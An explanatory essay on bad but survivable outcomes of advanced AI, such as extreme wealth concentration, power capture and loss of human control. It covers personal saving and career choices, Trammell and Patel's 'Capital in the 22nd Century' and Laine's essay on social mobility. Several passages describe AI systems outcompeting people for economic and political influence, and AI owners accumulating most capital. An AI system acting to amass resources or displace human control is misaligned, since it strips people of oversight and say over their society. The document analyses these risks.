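# Bad outcomes from AI short of human extinction, and whether personal choices now change one's own prospects in them

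## Survivable but bad outcomes, and what it means for a choice to matter

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave humanity alive and still turn out badly for most people. A few people might end up with most of the wealth, a small group might take power permanently, or people might lose their influence over the economy to the machines that run it. These outcomes get less attention than human extinction. Unlike extinction, they would leave some people better off than others, and what people do today might determine who fares better. The choices that come up most are how much to save, what to invest in, which career to follow, which country to belong to and what to do in politics.

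The usual argument for putting extinction first starts from misalignment, where AI systems have goals that differ from people's. On this view, most conceivable goals would lead to humanity's destruction if a powerful system pursued them to the limit. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog calls this a serious risk but argues that making AI go well involves much more than avoiding it.

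### The range of outcomes

Extreme inequality is the easiest of these outcomes to describe. Machines take over most work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, and most people own very little of them. This could happen without anyone breaking a law, and everyone could still live better than they do now.

One worry is that people will no longer be able to change their social position. Today a person born poor can work for pay, and talent or effort sometimes takes them a long way. If the market for human work disappeared, the main way to rise would be gone, and a family's standing would depend on what its members owned, or whom they knew, before the change. Rudolf Laine, in an essay quoted in Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* on Astral Codex Ten, describes children who live "in the shadow of their parents, with social mobility extinct". People in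 Silicon Valley call this fear the "permanent underclass".

When a few people rule, money matters less than force. Governments have always needed soldiers, police, clerks and taxpayers, and those people could refuse to cooperate. A ruler or company whose AI systems do all of that work can ignore a refusal and also take the property of rich people outside the ruling group.

Loss of human control means that no humans direct events any more, whatever their titles. It can happen without violence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the ordinary ways people get what they want, such as earning a salary, investing, making alliances and persuading others. It expects AI systems to beat people at them: "Outcompeting us as labor, outcompeting us as informed capital holders", and in political strategy too. On this account, if people lost only their jobs, the result would be a massive upheaval but probably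 not extinction. The greater danger is that they lose their other means of influence as well.

Another kind of bad outcome is a disaster that most people survive, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or a cyberattack that cuts off power and payments for weeks. Law, property and government may be largely unchanged afterwards. The danger to an individual is concentrated in a short period, when a share portfolio is not much help.

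One of these outcomes can lead to another. A disaster can give a government an excuse to seize emergency powers and keep them, and a very unequal society may be easier for a small group to take over.

Writers disagree about how likely these outcomes are. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander allows only "a tiny shoreline of possibilities that end in oligarch capture" between annihilation and plenty. Even then, he thinks, the oligarchs would give away enough for everyone else to live splendidly. He offers no numbers, and the piece is partly a joke. AI Impacts sees "every reason to expect ruin" through ordinary competition, even without an all-powerful AI that exterminates people. They disagree largely about who ends up with the wealth. Alexander pictures somewhat charitable human owners, while AI Impacts expects people to lose control of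 it.

### The economic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental work. Full automation means machines can do all economically useful work, including physical work, as well as people and more cheaply. A plumber, for example, might keep working for years after AGI if capable robots are scarce. The definition of full automation includes cost because an employer has little reason to bring in a machine that does the same job for twice the money.

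Capital is everything productive that people can own, such as machines, data centres, software and land, together with the financial claims on it. National income divides into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to owners. Many households receive some of each. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (2026), Americans earned wages and salaries at a rate of about $13.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and income from assets at about $4.7 trillion. These figures are only a rough guide to the shares, because the capital share also includes profits that companies keep. The worry about full automation is that almost all income would shift to the capital share. How much shifts depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour.

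To compare whole distributions, economists use the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. One way to calculate it is to take all possible pairs of people, average the gaps between them, and divide by twice the mean:

G = (average gap between two people) ÷ (2 × average holding)

With a Gini coefficient of 0.4, the holdings of two people chosen at random differ on average by 0.8 times the mean holding. The coefficient does not depend on how rich the society is, so it would stay the same if everyone's holdings grew tenfold.

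That tenfold rise would greatly improve a person's absolute position, meaning what they can consume, without changing their relative position, meaning where they stand compared with others. Alexander's worst case for his readers, a terraformed moon in somebody else's galaxy, combines a very high absolute position with a very low relative one. Some things, such as a home on the best street in town or political influence, depend on rank however rich a society becomes. A person who cares mainly about comfort and a person who cares about those things can therefore disagree about whether the same future is bad.

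### Who owns what today

Any shift of income towards capital would start from the ownership that exists now. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates this ownership for the United States every quarter. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff divide national totals for each kind of asset and debt among groups of households, using a survey of families that the bank carries out every three years. They interpolate between surveys and forecast after the latest one, so the figures for recent quarters are partly projections.

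The richest 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of all household net worth (what a household owns minus what it owes) in the second quarter of 2026, up from 31.1% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that this is the highest share since the series began in 1989 and puts the bottom half's share at 2.3%. The Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026) gives the bottom half $4.28 trillion, which is also 2.3% of the total of roughly $186 trillion. Beren puts the top 1%'s share of stocks and mutual funds at about 51%, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026) gives the figures for the other groups.

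| Households, ranked by net worth | Share of net worth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about 11% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The stock column leaves out pensions and retirement accounts. 24/7 Wall St. calculates that counting stock in retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share from 88% to about 82%. The column does include shares in private companies, such as founders' stakes that the general public cannot buy.

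Group totals understate the gap between individual households, because the bottom half contains fifty times as many households as the top 1%. As a group, the top 1% own 88 times as much stock as the bottom half. Per household, they own about 4,400 times as much stock and have about 700 times as much net worth. The average household in the bottom half has about $63,000 of net worth and $5,500 of stock. A family needed about $2.54 million to reach the top tenth in 2025.

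The four net-worth shares imply a Gini coefficient of at least about 0.75, which is what it would be if every household within each group had the same wealth. The true figure is higher because wealth is very unequal within the groups, with the top 0.1% of households alone holding 15% of the total.

The 0.6% figure for the bottom half's share of stocks is shaky. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), in its June release, put that share at 1.1% for the first quarter, after more than a year at about that level. A fall to 0.6% in three months would be odd, and a revision of the estimates seems more likely. Either way, the share is about 1% or less. The longer trend is clearer. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles, roughly the upper-middle class, held 17.2% of stocks in 1989, 21.2% in mid-2002 and 11.6% by early 2026, according to the Federal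 Reserve. Most of that decline came well before the current AI boom.

The accounts also cannot show whether families are becoming stuck in their current wealth positions. As the economist Eric Zwick points out in Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026), the accounts measure whoever is in the top group in a given quarter and do not follow the same families over time. They also assume that every group holds the same mix of stocks, so they cannot show who owns the AI companies. Zwick suspects that the widening gap at the very top comes from particular recent shocks and not from a deep change in the economy. Income inequality, unlike wealth inequality, appears to have fallen slightly in recent years. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7% after inflation while the mean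 fell 6%.

### When a choice helps the person who makes it

Saving an extra thousand dollars or changing career to prepare for these futures helps a person only if three conditions hold. First, the person must be alive. Second, whatever they gained must still have value. Shares, deeds and deposits are property claims, which are worth something only while someone enforces them, and a professional qualification can also lose its value. Third, redistribution (taxes, transfers or public ownership that move income or wealth from richer to poorer people) must not have given everyone the same thing anyway.

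Nobody knows which future will arrive, so the value of the choice is a sum over possible worlds:

V = Σ [ p(w) × s(w) × k(w) × n(w) × g(w) ] − c

Here w is one possible world and p(w) is its probability. The chance that this particular person is alive in it is s(w), which may be low for an eighty-year-old however well things go. The fraction of the gain that still counts is k(w), and n(w) is the fraction of what remains that redistribution has not made redundant. The personal gain itself, if all of it came through, is g(w). The cost of the choice today is c, and it stands outside the sum because the person pays it in every world, including those where nothing comes back. That is why extinction does not simply drop out of the calculation. The more likely it is, the more probable it becomes that the saver has given up a holiday for nothing. (Storing food for an emergency works a little differently,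 since the gain there is a higher s(w).)

The last factor in the sum, g(w), measures how much better a life goes, which depends on more than the amount of money gained. A small fund might pay for medicine in a harsh world, while one that has grown a thousandfold may add little to an already comfortable life in a world of great plenty. Someone who cares about rank will assign different values to both g(w) and n(w). A generous universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, makes emergency savings largely redundant, but it preserves a person's financial lead over the neighbours unless the taxes that fund it reduce that lead.

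Multiplying the averages of the factors gives the wrong answer because the factors are correlated. Property claims may be safest in a stable democracy that also redistributes heavily, so k(w) would be high where n(w) is low. Savings could be worth most where nobody redistributes, but rulers who refuse to share may also confiscate savings. A choice matters only in worlds where every factor is well above zero, and much of the argument over saving, shares and careers is about how likely those worlds are.

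### Improving one's place, or changing the odds

So far the probabilities have been fixed. A person can also try to shift them, by voting, campaigning, giving money or working on AI safety. Write u(w) for how well the person's life goes in world w, and Δ for a change that the person's action brings about. For small changes, the effect on the person's prospects is roughly

Σ [ p(w) × Δu(w) ] + Σ [ Δp(w) × u(w) ]

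In the first sum, the person gets a better place in some worlds, while the probability of each world stays the same. In the second, only the probabilities change. Because they add up to one, a good world becoming more likely means a bad one becoming less likely, and the second sum is large only when those worlds differ greatly for the person.

One person among billions changes the odds of each outcome very little, so the personal benefit of changing them is nearly always tiny. But that small change also affects everyone else, which a private investment mostly does not. The case for political action therefore depends heavily on whether a person counts other people's gains. Some choices affect both a person's own prospects within an outcome and the odds of that outcome, and one effect may be good while the other is bad. A job at an AI company could make someone richer in outcomes where wealth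 matters, but also make a worse outcome more likely.

Alexander firmly favors changing the odds. He would rather his readers help bring about broad prosperity than spend these years trying to own a slightly bigger moon than everyone else. He argues that if the next few years are the last chance to get rich, they are also the last chance to make a mark, because anyone who could change the world could find someone to pay them to do it, or not to. This argument overlooks collective influence. A voter could hardly sell a single vote for much, but millions of votes together can decide whether a country taxes the owners of its machines. People could still have that influence after the chance to get rich has gone.

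## Growing inequality when property rights survive: "Capital in the 22nd Century"

In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about who would own the world after full automation. They assume that governments keep enforcing property rights. Even then, they conclude, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, unless governments redistributed heavily. They think the way the economy worked in the past limited this kind of inequality, and that AI would remove that limit.

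### Why accumulation used to correct itself

The title alludes to *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow across generations until a war or a reckless heir interrupts it. Rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, for instance, the American universities with the largest endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. When the return on capital, r, is higher than the growth rate of the economy, g, a fortune whose owner spends little of the return grows faster than the average income. Economists often write this condition as r > g.

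Concentrated ownership makes incomes unequal only if the property brings in a lot of income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce most of America's carrots, yet this has almost no effect on inequality. Piketty's spiral works only if capital's share of income doesn't fall as the rich accumulate more capital, and he argued that this share tends to rise.

Most economists thought it would fall. A carpenter gets little use out of a third hammer, so the more hammers there are, the less their owners can charge for each. Meanwhile, workers with better equipment produce more, employers compete for them, and wages rise. If the return on capital falls fast enough, the owners' combined income shrinks even though they own more. Any one owner can still gain by saving, but at the other owners' expense. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of wells in a desert. Each can earn more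 by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so plentiful that nobody will pay much for it.

How fast the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. That is an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, and it corresponds to an elasticity of 2. If the economy uses an amount of capital K and an amount of labour L, and σ is constant, then

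capital share ÷ labour share = A × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where A is a constant that depends on the technology. When σ is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and the shares never change. Below 1 the exponent is negative, so more capital per worker means a smaller capital share. Above 1 it means a larger one.

Take an economy with a capital share of one third, which makes the ratio on the left 0.5, and let capital per worker rise 16-fold. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1, the ratio drops to 0.5 ÷ 16, or about 0.03, and the capital share ends up at 3%. With σ at 2 the exponent is ½, the ratio rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the capital share is 67%. The standard production function behind the formula also gives output and wages, if firms compete and the technology stays the same:

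| After a 16-fold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share (33% at the start) | 3% | 33% | 67% |
| Output, as a multiple of the start | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Wage, as a multiple of the start | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Owners' total income, as a multiple of the start | 0.13 | 2.5 | 8 |

Wages at least double in every column. They are nearly the same at 0.5 as at 2, but owners lose 87% of their income at 0.5 and end up with eight times as much at 2. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a more general result of this kind. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a labour share that depends only on the amount of capital per worker. As long as the labour share is above that level, further automation raises wages while reducing labour's share of output. A falling labour share therefore worsens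 workers' position relative to owners but doesn't necessarily lower their living standards.

### The evidence about the past

Trammell and Patel give three reasons for thinking Piketty was wrong about history. The capital share in rich countries stayed between about 20% and 40% for centuries, as one would expect if production needed both capital and labour, much as spending on left and right shoes stays in proportion. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. And among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

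"Capital in the 22nd Century" also argues that most innovations save labour, which suggests that labour is the input in short supply. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would focus on robots. The roughly steady growth of the leading economies also suggests that labour is the constraint. If capital could accumulate without being limited by the supply of workers, each improvement in technology could permanently raise the growth rate.

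Piketty's own evidence, as Trammell and Patel present it, is one episode in the middle of the 20th century, when Britain and France had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now. If σ were below 1, scarce capital should have earned a larger share of income, but its share dipped. However, both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which could have held its income down. The economist Matthew Rognlie also found that the pattern reverses after allowing for depreciation and changing prices and leaving out housing, which does not work alongside labour as a factory does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) draws on another of his papers to make a similar point, that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from markups, the margin that firms charge above their costs. Expensive housing and weak competition can make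 a society more unequal, but they are not evidence that machines replace workers easily.

Recent data are less clear. The capital share in the US nonfarm business sector has risen to as much as 44%. But Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, mentioned research in which the labour share has not fallen at all if one applies the same accounting rules throughout. He was speaking in a June 2026 discussion with Trammell that Patel hosted. On balance the case against Piketty's reading of the past looks strong, though the evidence comes from an economy in which nothing has been completely automated. Trammell noted in the same discussion that even computers and electronics have a capital share of only about 50% when one counts the work that went into the machines that make them.

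### What full automation would change

Capital has lost value as it accumulated because there were too few people to work with it. Robots that could do everything a worker does would remove that shortage, since they could also build, operate and repair other robots. The return on each machine would fall slowly or not at all, σ would be above 1, and saving by the rich would raise the capital share, which it used to lower.

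In the simplest version, a robot does the same work as a person. With nine robots for every worker, workers do a tenth of the work and receive a tenth of the income, and with 99 robots they receive 1%. Their share can shrink this way without wages falling. Trammell and Patel define "full automation" a little more loosely than the cost-based definition does. They require only that machines could produce every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs, perhaps very well-paid ones, while almost all income came from owning capital.

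In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo give a reason to doubt that optimism about wages. In their model, automation raises the return on wealth, so part of the productivity gain goes to people who already own assets. This makes stagnant wages more likely, along with stagnant incomes at the bottom. The more saving rises in response to higher returns, the more new capital pushes those returns back down, and the more of the gain goes to workers rather than owners. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes the return gap in their model as a generalisation of Piketty's r minus g.

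### From unequal wealth to unequal income

Once income comes from capital, its distribution depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They originally gave 0.83 for wealth but changed it after UBS took down the report containing that figure. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

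If everyone's wealth were in shares of one fund that owned all the world's capital, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a coefficient of about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect something worse, because poorer people tend to own the wrong kind of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is no use for making chips, robots or electricity. The very rich are also unlikely to compete for it, as they might for the world's most beautiful beach. Even a boom in land prices would not help much, because little of a typical home's value is the value of land as such. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

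Company shares should do much better, and their ownership is far more concentrated. No one seems to publish a Gini coefficient for stocks, so Trammell and Patel estimate one from the 2023 holdings of four groups of households. The richest 1% held 54% of stocks, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6% and the bottom half held 1%. Assuming equal holdings within each group gives a Gini coefficient of 0.90, and they think the true figure is probably well above that. Ownership of AI start-ups is even more unequal.

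Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95, though this figure is an illustration and not the output of a model. A society would have that coefficient if 5% of people divided all the income equally and the other 95% received nothing. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Inequality would settle at a fixed level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, escaped shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of income and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel doubt that everyone will save the same fraction or earn the same return.

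### How differences in saving compound

Suppose two people have equal fortunes and both earn 20% a year, a return that would be extraordinary today but is modest for a world of self-replicating factories. One saves 90% of the income and the other saves half, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the ratio between them is

(1.18 ÷ 1.10)^30 ≈ 8.2

The heavier saver started with the same wealth as the lighter saver and now has about eight times as much. At a return of 5%, the same habits would leave the heavier saver with only about 1.8 times as much. When returns are high, small differences in temperament lead to large differences in wealth, and the lighter saver has no rising wage to help them catch up.

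To build this lead, the heavy saver has to spend less for many years. If both start with $1 million, the heavy saver would spend $20,000 in the first year and the other would spend $100,000. The heavy saver would need about 23 years to outspend the other each year while still saving 90%. Someone who wants to enjoy the money therefore has reason to save less and accept a smaller fortune.

Differences in returns compound in the same way. If two families start with the same wealth and reinvest everything, but one earns 20% a year and the other 17%, the first has about twice as much after 30 years. Large fortunes have often earned higher returns because some investments have fixed costs and some of the fastest-growing companies are closed to the general public. AI could narrow this gap in returns by making good financial advice cheap. Trammell and Patel think the gap is unlikely to vanish, and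 they see no reason why the poor should ever earn higher returns than the rich.

The spiral continues only if somebody keeps saving for a very long time. In the June discussion, Imas doubted that people usually behave this way. He said rich industrialists have wanted admiration, and many ended up buying things and building libraries. If they have enough of everything, he added, the return on capital will also fall and they will have less reason to invest. Trammell replied that some people already have limitless ambitions for their money, but they have not taken over the economy because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the fortune. A few such people are enough for the argument to hold, because someone who never has enough will rationally save more than someone who does, and so will end up with most of the wealth.

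### Inheritance when nobody earns a wage

Most young people today start with little capital, earn wages, and save some of them for retirement. In the meantime, their savings finance equipment that makes the next generation of workers more productive. Full automation would break that cycle. Children's eventual wealth would depend on how much wealth their parents had per child and what fraction of it they passed on. An upbringing that taught skills or good habits would count for very little in the labour market.

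Spending a fortune would also become almost irreversible. A family that wastes half its money today can recover if someone in the next generation becomes a surgeon or a successful entrepreneur. In the automated economy, it would stay half as rich as a family that started with the same wealth and behaved identically afterwards. New companies also change who is rich today, since their founders and early employees often overtake families with inherited wealth, but Trammell and Patel expect that to end when the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

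Longer lives would add to the gap between generations. If parents hold on to their wealth until they die, and returns are high, each person could be poor for most of life and then many times richer in the last few decades. Trammell and Patel think parents might respond by giving money away much earlier. They also expect more families to set up trusts that prevent descendants from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way, because US law requires them to pay out only 5% of their assets a year, which would barely slow the growth of a foundation earning several times as much.

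### Taking the right amount of risk

How fast a fortune grows depends on how well its owner invests as well as how much they save. Trammell and Patel assume that AI advisers will eventually make investors' own skill irrelevant, since people with the same budget could buy the same advice. Investors would still differ in how much risk they accepted.

The benchmark is the Kelly rule, a formula for the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. It uses the logarithm because gains and losses compound, so an investor who loses half must double what is left to recover. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, the Kelly stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth. With a 60% chance of winning, that is 20%. After 100 such bets, of which 60 win, a gambler who staked 20% of their wealth each time has 7.5 times the original sum. Staking 5% each time would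 have produced 2.4 times the original sum, and staking 50% would have lost 97% of it.

Large stakes still give the highest average result because a few extraordinarily lucky gamblers pull the average up, but most people who take them fall behind. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and some people invest in roughly the Kelly way, their combined share of the world's wealth tends towards 100% over an unlimited period. This mathematical result doesn't make the rule wise for everyone, since someone who hates losing money can reasonably take less risk and accept a smaller fortune.

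### Advice for people who care about rank

Trammell and Patel address their advice to readers who want a noticeable share of the world's future wealth, for themselves, their heirs or a cause they support. They recommend starting to accumulate capital as early as possible, acquiring a stake in private companies that hold valuable AI technology, or founding one, and preferring assets that can move abroad if a shock or a tax hits the country. They also recommend taking unusually large risks until one is among the world's richest, though they warn that "you will probably go bust". Anyone who becomes that rich should, in their view, save almost everything, switch to a strategy that avoids ruin, and restrict what future heirs can do with the wealth.

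The bets above show why the switch makes sense. A person who stakes everything on each of ten bets and wins them all ends up with 1,024 times the original sum, but the chance of that is about one in 165. A Kelly gambler who wins all ten ends up with only about six times the original sum. Someone who insists on closing a thousandfold gap quickly therefore has to accept that they will probably lose everything.

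For someone who cares about comfort, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. If $10,000 earns 20% a year and half the return is reinvested, it grows to about $174,000 in 30 years and by then pays for about $17,000 of spending a year. A $10 billion fortune managed the same way would remain a million times larger, so the small saver's relative position would not improve. But a small saver who went bust would lose an income for life in a world that might offer no wages. Trammell said in June 2026 that if AI is productive enough to automate a great deal of work, returns should be high or prices should be falling fast, so small savings would buy a lot.

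That prospect excludes people who have nothing to invest. A household that spends its whole wage on rent and food gains nothing from a 20% return, and if it loses the wage, it may never get another chance to invest. So a person's ability to save before the change may matter more than their willingness, and advice to save early is least useful to the people with the most at stake.

### Would labour's share really fall to nothing?

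The economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of the argument. He finds it plausible that AI will make capital an easy substitute for labour and that capital's share of income will rise a long way, perhaps from 30% to 70%. But he argues that the share would approach 100% only if capital replaced labour perfectly in every task or kept growing forever relative to labour.

He overstates the effect of perfect substitution when he writes that labour would become worthless however much capital existed. If a robot and a person do identical work, the wage falls to the cost of the robot, which need not be zero, and labour's share of income depends on how many robots there are. So even with perfect substitution, that share disappears only if capital grows without limit.

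Albrecht's stronger objection questions whether capital can keep growing without end. People will keep adding capital only while the return on the next machine covers its loss of value (depreciation, δ) and the reward that savers want for waiting (ρ). For endless growth, the return has to stay above δ + ρ no matter how many machines already exist. Fast progress makes this harder because it raises depreciation by making last year's machines obsolete. With depreciation of 30% a year and a reward of 3%, every new machine must earn more than 33% a year. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and Albrecht thinks the capital share could then settle at 60%, 70% or 80%, with workers receiving the rest.

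Machines lose value because newer ones do the same work for less, and this calculation leaves out the benefit to people buying new machines. If the price of a given amount of machine work falls by 25% in a year, the owner of an old machine loses money, but each new dollar of saving buys a third more work. The quantity of machine work can therefore keep growing even if saving doesn't. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and with Albrecht's figure of about 5% for physical wear, the required return would drop from 33% to roughly 8%. The 33% hurdle is unlikely to be permanent in either case.

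Shortages of land, energy or materials are a more lasting obstacle. Trammell and Patel accept that natural resources, which now account for about 5% of world income, might one day account for nearly all of it. That could slow capital accumulation and leave labour with some income, but most of the gains from scarcity would go to people who own land and mines.

Inequality would rise substantially even if the capital share stopped at 70%. Suppose wages have a Gini coefficient of 0.4 and capital income one of 0.9, and the same people are at the top of both. The coefficient for total income is then the average of the two, weighted by their shares, and raising the capital share from one third to 70% adds about 0.18. This method gives too high a figure for today, so the change is more informative than the level. Adding 0.18 to the current US coefficient of 0.42 gives about 0.60, close to South Africa's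 record high. People would still earn something from work, however, so their choice of career would still matter. Albrecht is right that this middle stage would last a long time even if the economy were heading for the extreme. His dispute with Trammell and Patel over taxing capital matters most in practice during that stage.

During that stage, wages might become more equal. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses household data and a model of work tasks, and finds that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing people with high incomes. But AI might also make those workers more productive, and they are better placed to gain from higher returns on capital, both of which could offset the effect. A well-paid lawyer, for example, might gain more from shares than they lost in salary, which a displaced clerk with no shares could not do.

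### What if people keep paying for people?

Some goods are valuable partly because a human provides them, such as a concert, a football match or the company of a nurse. Trammell considers these in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a sequel to the essay. He begins with a case where they rescue the labour share completely. Let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

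where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and humans at most one, so this person has only a mild taste for human company. Prices follow the value of one more unit of each good. If L stays at 1, machine-made goods take 91% of spending when K is 1, 48% when K is 5, and about 1% when K is 10. There are so many machine-made goods by then that another one is worth almost nothing. Nearly all income goes to singers, athletes and carers, and Trammell jokes that the right preparation might be to take up the banjo instead of investing in Nvidia.

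He nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because the range of machine-made goods will keep growing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, growth brought new goods such as cars and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny share of income. The original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, after other firms invented alternatives. AI could invent such alternatives faster than people ever have. Time is also scarce, so people who spend an evening with a human performer must give up whatever spectacular entertainment machines could offer.

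Imas is less sure. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print by a human than for one by an AI. When the print was one of 500, the premium for the human's work shrank sharply, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. He reads this as evidence that buyers value a connection with a particular person. He also thinks economists lack the data to say how many jobs depend on such feelings. He includes jobs like medicine, where a machine might do everything except deliver the diagnosis. Trammell called the effect on the overall capital share "ambiguous" in that discussion, though his central prediction was still that the labour share would fall.

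Trammell's argument about people who never have enough also applies here. If those people end up with most of the wealth, the economy will mainly produce what they want. A million music lovers would keep a million musicians in work, but the musicians' combined pay could still be a negligible part of an economy in which a few owners spend almost everything on more machines. The musicians might still live well. In the most straightforward models, wages rise in absolute terms, but Trammell takes no stand on whether they will and allows that they could fall to zero.

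### Would people still be the owners?

In *Dos Capital*, his reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, calling this "basic math," but he attacks the premises, several of which Trammell and Patel leave unstated. The argument requires that humans survive, that they remain the main owners of capital and make sensible decisions about it when AI systems can outthink them, and that private property holds at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies.

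Mowshowitz's central doubt is about AI systems that own capital themselves. An AI doesn't need to spend money on food or holidays, so it could reinvest everything it earns. At a 20% return, after 30 years it would have nearly 14 times as much as an equally skilled person who started with the same amount and saved half their returns, and Mowshowitz expects AI systems to be the better investors. The rule that the most patient owners end up with most of the wealth would then favour AI systems over any human family. Governments could forbid AI systems to own property, but he thinks that would make it difficult for them to do business or for the property system to keep working. Trammell and Patel avoid the problem by treating AI as something that people own and take advice from.

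Mowshowitz also disputes that the outcome would be bad. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies, as long as the political order was stable. He concedes that people have good reason to fear great fortunes, because wealth can buy political power.

That concession leaves fewer scenarios in which the race for rank would be worthwhile. If voters kept control, Mowshowitz would expect them to tax the largest fortunes heavily. If they lost it, whoever had power could decide whose property claims still counted. The winners in Trammell and Patel's account need a state that protects enormous fortunes for generations without heavily taxing or seizing them. Such a state is possible, but a person who gives up decades of spending, or risks probable ruin, to do well under it is betting that it will exist as well as that the economic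 predictions are right.

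## The end of social mobility: Rudolf Laine's essay and the "permanent underclass"

Trammell and Patel are mainly concerned with how wide the gap between rich and poor would become. Another worry is that families would permanently keep the rank they held when full automation arrived. The best-known version of this argument is Rudolf Laine's essay "By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI", published on his blog, No Set Gauge, at the end of 2024. Laine was responding to a claim he had often heard, that money won't matter after AGI.

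Laine assumes that AI does the great majority of paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so most human work has almost no market value. Many readers thought the essay was about inequality between people, so he later added a note correcting them. He was more worried about humanity's collective position, and about whether people could still change their society once the powerful no longer needed anyone's work.

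### How ability beats wealth today

A rich person can buy a factory or a data center fairly easily, but finding people who will make good use of it is harder. Laine's main example is the rocket industry. Jeff Bezos started Blue Origin in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion, and Elon Musk started SpaceX two years later. Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history and came to employ nearly as many people, yet SpaceX is far ahead. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat the well-funded Samuel Langley to piloted flight.

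Talent is hard to hire partly because people who aren't good at a field can rarely tell who is. Talented people are also scarce, and fewer still have credentials, so cautious employers compete for the same few. Many of those people want something besides pay. A mathematician may care about elegance, and a gifted founder may be a bad employee. Venture capital depends on talent being hard to hire, because investors give large sums to a few people in a small company in the expectation that they will beat rivals with far more capital.

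AI workers would remove these obstacles. If one AI system turned out to be a brilliant researcher, anyone who could afford the computers could run one copy of it, or ten thousand. Each copy would cost less than a human researcher and work on whatever its owner chose. A venture fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI, without human founders.

Talented people without money would then have lost their usual way of overtaking the untalented rich. Laine also considers other ways to rise. He expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, and he suspects that no human thinker's ideas would stand out among the many produced by AI. Politics might change least, because voters probably want human politicians and politicians set the rules.

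Governments could still redistribute wealth by law, but Laine doubts they would. He relies on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large reductions in inequality in the past to total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. He also expects countries racing to build AI to court the owners of capital. History is a weaker guide here than he suggests, since no past government could tax an economy that ran without workers.

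### A richer and more static Norway

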